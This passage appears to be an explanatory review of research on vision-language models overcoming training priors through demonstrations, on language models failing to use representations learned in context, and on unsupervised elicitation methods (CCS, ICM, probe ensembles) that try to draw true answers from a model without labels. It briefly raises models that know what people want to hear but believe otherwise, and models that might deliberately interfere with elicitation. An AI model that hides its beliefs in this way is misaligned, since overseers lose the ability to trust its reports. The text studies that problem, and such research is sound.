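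This kind of error could mean that a model can't see the extra leg, or that its knowledge of pumas overrides what it sees. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Kun Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to distinguish between these explanations. They reasoned that a few pictures of other animals, each with the correct number of legs, can show a model that it should count but can't teach it how.

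Their benchmark has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Some pictures match expectation, and others, such as one of a peacock with three legs, contradict it. An image generator produced both kinds, so that models could not identify the altered pictures by signs of image generation. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept a picture only if both labels matched the intended answer, and 510 of the 936 altered pictures passed.

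Two further settings test what a model can do when no familiar answer competes with the correct one. In the first, the model answers the same questions about plain coloured shapes. The second also replaces the names of the shapes with phrases such as "target object", so the model has to work out from the demonstrations which shape the question is about.

Each prompt contained up to 32 demonstrations. The researchers balanced the possible answers as evenly as they could and mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones. If every demonstration had shown a three-legged animal, a model could have learned to answer "3" regardless of the picture. The researchers averaged the results over ten sets of demonstrations.

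With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 percentage points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The table gives the changes by task, with altered pictures first and ordinary ones second.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 / −5.7 | +8.6 / 0 | +32.6 / −7.0 | +29.4 / −6.3 |
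| Colour | +0.3 / +6.2 | +6.7 / +3.3 | +15.3 / −3.8 | +18.9 / +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +2.3 / +8.8 | +4.8 / +7.5 | +12.3 / 0 | +15.6 / +0.2 |
| Direction | +8.5 / +6.6 | −11.5 / +0.5 | +21.0 / −0.5 | +39.8 / +3.0 |
| Position | +1.2 / −0.9 | −3.4 / +7.8 | +5.2 / −0.2 | +12.3 / +2.9 |

The largest model's five gains on altered pictures average about 23 points, not 27, so the exact overall gain is uncertain. But both large models gained more on altered pictures than on ordinary ones in every task. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, they should have helped with both kinds of picture.

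The small models gained less, and in half of their results the ordinary pictures improved more than the altered ones, as would be expected if the models were learning the format. Small models' scores also depended little on which answer went with which picture. When Kun Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers in 32 demonstrations of plain shapes, the 235-billion-parameter model's score fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while a 2-billion-parameter model's score barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%.

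The drop in accuracy on ordinary counting pictures fits the idea that demonstrations make a large model count instead of recalling the usual number. Recalling that dogs have four legs gives the right answer for nearly every dog, so a model that counts badly will make more mistakes if it counts the legs in the picture instead.

Both the gains and the losses may have another explanation. Many animals in the demonstrations had the wrong number of legs. A Bayesian learner would infer that such animals were common in this prompt and lower its prior for the usual number, even if it examined the picture no more closely than before.

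A control with plain shapes helps to separate these explanations. Across all the counting pictures, demonstrations with animals raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy from 32.1% to 54.4%. Demonstrations of counting plain shapes raised it to 43.5%, about half the gain, although they contained no information about odd animals. Replacing the demonstrated pictures with blank images lowered accuracy to 28.4%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from being shown a counting task, and either explanation could account for the rest.

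### What the models look at

A vision-language model divides an image into patches and computes activations for each. The researchers translated these activations into approximate words. In the peacock picture, some patches translated as "peacock", which supports the familiar answer, and others as "leg", which supports the correct one. With 16 demonstrations, all four models they examined gave less attention to patches supporting the familiar answer and more to patches supporting the correct one.

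Attention alone doesn't show what caused an answer, so they also blocked the image patches that supported the familiar answer. Without any demonstrations, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's score from 32.1% to 46.3% on counting and from 80.3% to 95.3% on colour. Blocking the same number of random patches lowered the counting score to 28.2% and raised the colour score only to 83.8%. Blocking the patches that supported the familiar answer also improved Gemma-4 31B on all five tasks and raised its counting score from 40.9% to 58.8%.

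For direction and position, no single patch represents the familiar answer, so the researchers blocked the patches that identified the object. The gains were smaller, between 1.7 and 6.1 points.

### Whether the ability was there all along

Kun Wang and colleagues infer that when demonstrations correct an error, the model already had the ability it needed. That inference depends on the assumption that 16 demonstrations are too few to teach the ability.

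They tested the assumption with 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes. Models have difficulty counting that many shapes, and the pictures have no familiar answer to override. Demonstrations did not help consistently, and they lowered accuracy for some numbers, including 10 and 15. A few examples apparently do not teach a model to count well. Demonstrations also helped less on the altered animals with four or five legs than on those with fewer.

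The blocking experiment supports the inference more directly because it gives the model nothing to learn from. If hiding the patches that look like a tiger lets a model name the tiger's unusual colour, the model could already recognise that colour.

The models' counting ability was at best partial. Even with 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B counted the legs correctly in only 35.8% of the altered pictures, while guessing among five answers would give 20%. Gemma-4 31B improved from 21.3% without demonstrations to 70.1% with them, which is stronger evidence that a prior had been masking a real ability to count.

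The direction task produced the largest gain but is harder to interpret. Every altered picture showed an object facing up or down, and every ordinary one showed it facing front, back, left or right. Without demonstrations, a model might rarely answer "up" or "down" simply because those answers are unusual. Sixteen balanced demonstrations include each of them at least twice, which could remove the bias against these labels without changing how the model processes the picture.

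Demonstrations can also clear up a misunderstanding. They raised Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy at judging the direction of plain shapes from 15.0% to 99.9%. The model could evidently see which way the shapes pointed. Since there was no familiar object to mislead it, something other than knowledge about objects had caused its errors, perhaps the wording of the question. Improvement after demonstrations therefore suggests that the model already had the ability, but it doesn't show what had been suppressing it.

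If demonstrations fail to correct an error, we can infer even less about its cause, because the model may lack the ability or its prior may be too strong for that much evidence to override. The plain shapes test counting ability separately. Qwen3-VL 32B counted plain circles correctly 93.8% of the time without demonstrations, so poor counting in general can't explain its errors on animals. However, legs are harder to tell apart than circles, so some of the errors may still be visual.

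### Encoding a structure without using it

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use the information found in its activations, as researchers sometimes conclude it can. It uses the task from Park and colleagues, in which a long list of neighbouring words leads a model to represent the hidden grid that determines which words are neighbours.

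In the first test, the models had to give a valid next word. Four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families usually succeeded when the list was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did much worse when the list was in the user's message and the answer came a few formatting markers later. Their representations mirrored the layout at least as well in the second case, so the information was present but the models failed to use it. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert.

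The second test required the models to use the layout for a new task. After the list, the prompt included examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and the models had to name the partner of a new word. They mostly did poorly. Their best scores, on a four-by-four grid of words, were about 40%. For a one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the list would have scored 33%.

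The models did much better when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, and some exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. Neither longer lists nor solved puzzles with the same grid and rule helped, although the solved puzzles should have made it clear that the list was relevant.

One would expect these failures if the models were copying with induction circuits. Copying is enough to continue the list, but not to answer a question about two steps, because the list never shows a pair that is two steps apart. The grid in the activations might then be a by-product of copying instead of a map the model uses.

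Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did somewhat better. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the puzzle almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout. They could also usually identify that a list came from a grid and give the grid's size, which is easier than working out where each word belongs.

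Finding a feature in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that a prompt can make the model follow that feature. A model's activations might encode a review's final punctuation mark even if the model never uses the mark to choose a label. Blocking image patches gave stronger evidence because it changed the models' answers. Those tests also involved skills the models had learned in training, such as recognising colours, whereas the grid existed only in the prompt.

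## When no one can supply the labels that would settle the rule

Disambiguating examples help only if somebody knows their correct labels, and sometimes nobody does. Suppose a user wants a model to label medical claims as true or false, including claims that doctors can't yet check. The user can write demonstrations from settled claims, but "true" and "what doctors believe" give the same labels for those claims. Only claims that doctors get wrong would separate the two features, and the doctors' labels for them would match "what doctors believe" instead of "true".

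Some researchers therefore try to get true answers from a model without any labels, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. Without labels, nothing outside the model favours truth over a competing feature, so which feature the method finds depends on the model's feature preferences, as it does with underspecified demonstrations.

### Any yes-or-no feature can pass for knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, gave an early statement of the problem. They studied contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a model's knowledge in its activations. CCS turns each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the activations, gives each text a probability p of being true. Training adjusts the probe to make this sum as small as possible over all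 the questions:

[ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is zero when either probability is zero, so it penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet these conditions, although the inventors of CCS expected few features other than knowledge to do so. Such a feature h gives each question a 0 or a 1, for example according to whether it contains the letter k. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, both loss terms are zero for every question. The proof shows that such a probe is possible, not that training will find it. Which probe CCS finds depends on inductive biases, including those of the model, the prompt and the training method.

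To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS and two other unsupervised methods scored about 50% on sentiment. The other two mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did the same.

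The methods also followed an opinion that the researchers inserted at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". They may have found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt.

A less obvious version gave Alice a general habit instead of a stated opinion. In the demonstrations, she classified texts by topic correctly, except those about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one.

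Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to face the same difficulty. Predicting internet text requires a model to keep track of what different people and groups believe. A group's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so a search for consistent answers could find the group's beliefs instead of the truth.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that uses in-context learning instead of a probe. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that predict one another when the model sees them as demonstrations. It gives a labelled dataset D the score

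U(D) = α × Σ log P( yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples ) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can confidently predict each label from the rest. The constant α sets how much this counts against contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both having the label "True". Without the penalty, giving every example the same label could also score well. The search runs as follows:

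1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and give the new one whichever label the model finds most probable.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples and prefer the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

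Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search escape a poor starting point. With the published settings, ICM would accept a 5-point loss about 61% of the time at the first step, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth. The finished labels then serve as demonstrations or fine-tuning data.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Of the 16 ways to label the four claims "True" or "False", only four avoid contradictions, and two of those also follow a single idea. The first marks only the claims in favour of honesty and correct code "True", and the second flips every label. Only the usual meanings of "harmless" and "True" make the first more probable.

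The same reasoning applies to competing features. A set of 100 reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews of movies and restaurants, can be labelled coherently by sentiment or by topic. If the model predicts each sentiment label with 95% probability and each topic label with 80%, the log probabilities sum to −5.1 for sentiment and −22.3 for topic, so sentiment has the higher score. The search may also reinforce an early preference for one feature, because each label it adds becomes a demonstration for the next. Unlike a user's labels, these demonstrations contain no outside information about which feature is intended.

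On standard tests, Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on true labels. They scored 77.0% compared with 78.1% at judging solutions to maths problems, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on common misconceptions. At guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, ICM was about 80% accurate and people were 60% accurate.

ICM's search may contribute little to its results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, came close to matching true labels on several of the same datasets with much simpler methods. One of these, bootstrapping, asks the model for labels, uses them as demonstrations, and repeats. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one run, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They warn that these datasets contain no common feature more salient than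 the truth, so success on them doesn't show what would happen if people's mistaken beliefs were more salient.

### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as better. The model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

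They attribute this to the preference not being "salient" to the model, whose concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. But the model could presumably detect the word "sun", and labels based on it would have been consistent and easy to predict from one another. ICM may have found another coherent feature, such as literary quality, or none. In either case, labels unrelated to the sun would score about 50%.

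The model could not have known the designers' taste in advance, though a few labelled pairs might have revealed the intended feature. Truth is different because the model may know the answer and still label by some other feature. In a comment on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the LessWrong post that announced ICM, one researcher wrote that the important cases are those where a model knows what people want to hear and believes something different.

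### Truth against a professor's opinion

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests closer to that situation. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Some of their methods prompt the model and compare the probabilities it gives the two answers, while others train a probe on its activations.

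| Method | Type | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | prompting | none |
| Random few-shot | prompting | random labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | prompting | the model's own earlier answers |
| True-label few-shot | prompting | true labels for the task |
| CCS, or main direction of variation (PCA) | probe | none in training |
| Easy-to-hard | probe | true labels for easy comparisons of numbers |
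| Supervised probe | probe | true labels for the task |

The methods that use true labels for the task serve as ceilings, since a user whose questions no one can answer could not run them. Even CCS and PCA get a little help from true labels, which Canavan and colleagues use to choose which end of each method's scale means "true". They ran bootstrapping instead of ICM because bootstrapping had produced similarly accurate labels with far fewer resources.

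In the first test, Canavan and colleagues gave the model a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution and asked which was more correct. They then added one competing feature at a time to a randomly chosen solution. In one version, the prompt included the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by that solution's answer. In another, the solution had extra or altered punctuation, and in a third, it was written in the past or future tense.

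| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Professor's agreement | fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | stayed within 2 points |

A 10-point fall in accuracy can hide a much larger effect. The professor was right about half the time, so a method that always agreed with the professor would score about 50%. If a method's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, it might now be right on 90% of the problems where the professor is right but only 40% of those where the professor is wrong.

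Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it was more salient. It is also better evidence than extra exclamation marks, which give no reason to prefer a solution. Professors are usually right about school maths, and nothing in an unlabelled dataset states that this one is no better than chance. A model that gave weight to the professor may have been trying to judge truth and relied on a bad source.

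### What true labels would add

Prompting with true labels could correct that mistake. Among 16 such demonstrations, about eight would be disambiguating examples because their labels would contradict the professor. Bootstrapping can instead reinforce the mistake. If the model's answers match the professor's in the first round, they become demonstrations of agreeing with the professor in the next.

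True labels can help even when the researchers have added no competing feature. On the ordinary version of the maths task, Shrivastava and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but rose to about 68% with 16 true ones. On a dataset where the model chose the more helpful of two replies, random labels worked about as well as true ones, presumably because the model already favoured the intended feature. True labels should therefore matter most when another feature leads the model to wrong answers, although a strong enough prior could still outweigh a handful of them.

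For a probe, the corresponding comparison is with a supervised probe, which also serves as a control for ability.

### Questions that the prompt fails to settle

Two further datasets already contained competing features. One contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with labels for factual correctness and political leaning that are unrelated to each other. The other contains comments from news sites, with labels including toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt named the intended feature, for example by asking whether "the given political statement is factually correct".

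| Prompt asked about | What the answers mostly matched | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | political leaning | none |
| Factual correctness | political leaning | ensembles of PCA probes |
| Sexual explicitness | toxicity, about as much as explicitness or more | bootstrapped few-shot |

Canavan and colleagues conclude that most of the methods label by the most salient feature, whatever the prompt asks for. Some of the failure on political statements may come from missing knowledge. A statement's wording often reveals its political leaning, but checking whether it is true may require a particular unemployment figure that an 8-billion-parameter model hasn't learned.

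Using a base model probably matters too, since instructions worked much better on the instruction-tuned GPT-3 than on the base version. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues had to make Alice repeat her opinion several times to distract the methods as clearly on an instruction-tuned model. Today's instruction-tuned models, which can also reason before they answer, might follow a question about factual correctness more reliably.

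### Combining many probes

The ensembles rest on the hope that a model represents truth as one of its features, even if it isn't the most salient. Each adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, whose directions are either random or the main ones in which the activations vary. One version gives a probe a positive weight if it agrees with the running total on more than half of the examples, and a negative weight otherwise. The other gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy number comparisons.

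Ensembles of PCA probes followed factual correctness more than political leaning, but they failed when toxicity competed with sexual explicitness. Adjusting the probes so that their scores varied equally made the ensembles worse on the maths problems with the professor. An earlier remedy, which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, did not noticeably help CCS or PCA on those problems either.

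Easy labels provide some outside evidence. Comparisons of numbers have no political leaning, so a probe that tracks only politics should do badly on them and get little weight. But these comparisons can't separate truth from what people believe, because people know which of two numbers is larger. The easy labels therefore don't determine whether a probe should follow truth or belief on the doctors' mistaken claims.

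Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, although Wen and colleagues got their best-known results by fine-tuning. They also left out models that might deliberately interfere with the search, and more demanding tests of consistency. Their main practical warning is that these failures can go unnoticed, because a user without true labels can't see that a method has found political leaning instead of truth.

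### Whether salience explains anything

In this work, a salient feature is one that a method tends to find when no labels favour it over the others. This definition makes salience close to a feature preference measured without demonstrations. It also makes the explanation potentially circular, because Canavan and colleagues infer the salience of the professor's opinion from the damage it does, and then use that salience to explain the damage.

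Salience would explain more if researchers could measure it one way and use that measurement to predict something else. PCA offers a measure because it finds the direction along which a model's activations vary most. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS, which has a quite different aim, agreed with PCA more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that some features stand out in the activations regardless of the method used to find them.

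But the methods do not always agree. With the same activations, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, and the rest did not. Bootstrapped prompting gave different results from the other methods on sexual explicitness. Salience therefore depends on the method as well as the model and the data, just as a feature preference depends on both the model and its prompt.

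Wen and colleagues also use "salient" in a slightly different sense. The sun was easy to detect in the poems, but they call it non-salient because the model doesn't connect it with which poem is better. The model may have favored political leaning partly because it does connect that feature with factual correctness. To separate the two senses, researchers could rank features by how much they stand out in the activations when the prompt asks no question, then test whether that ranking predicts which features distort the answers to several different questions.
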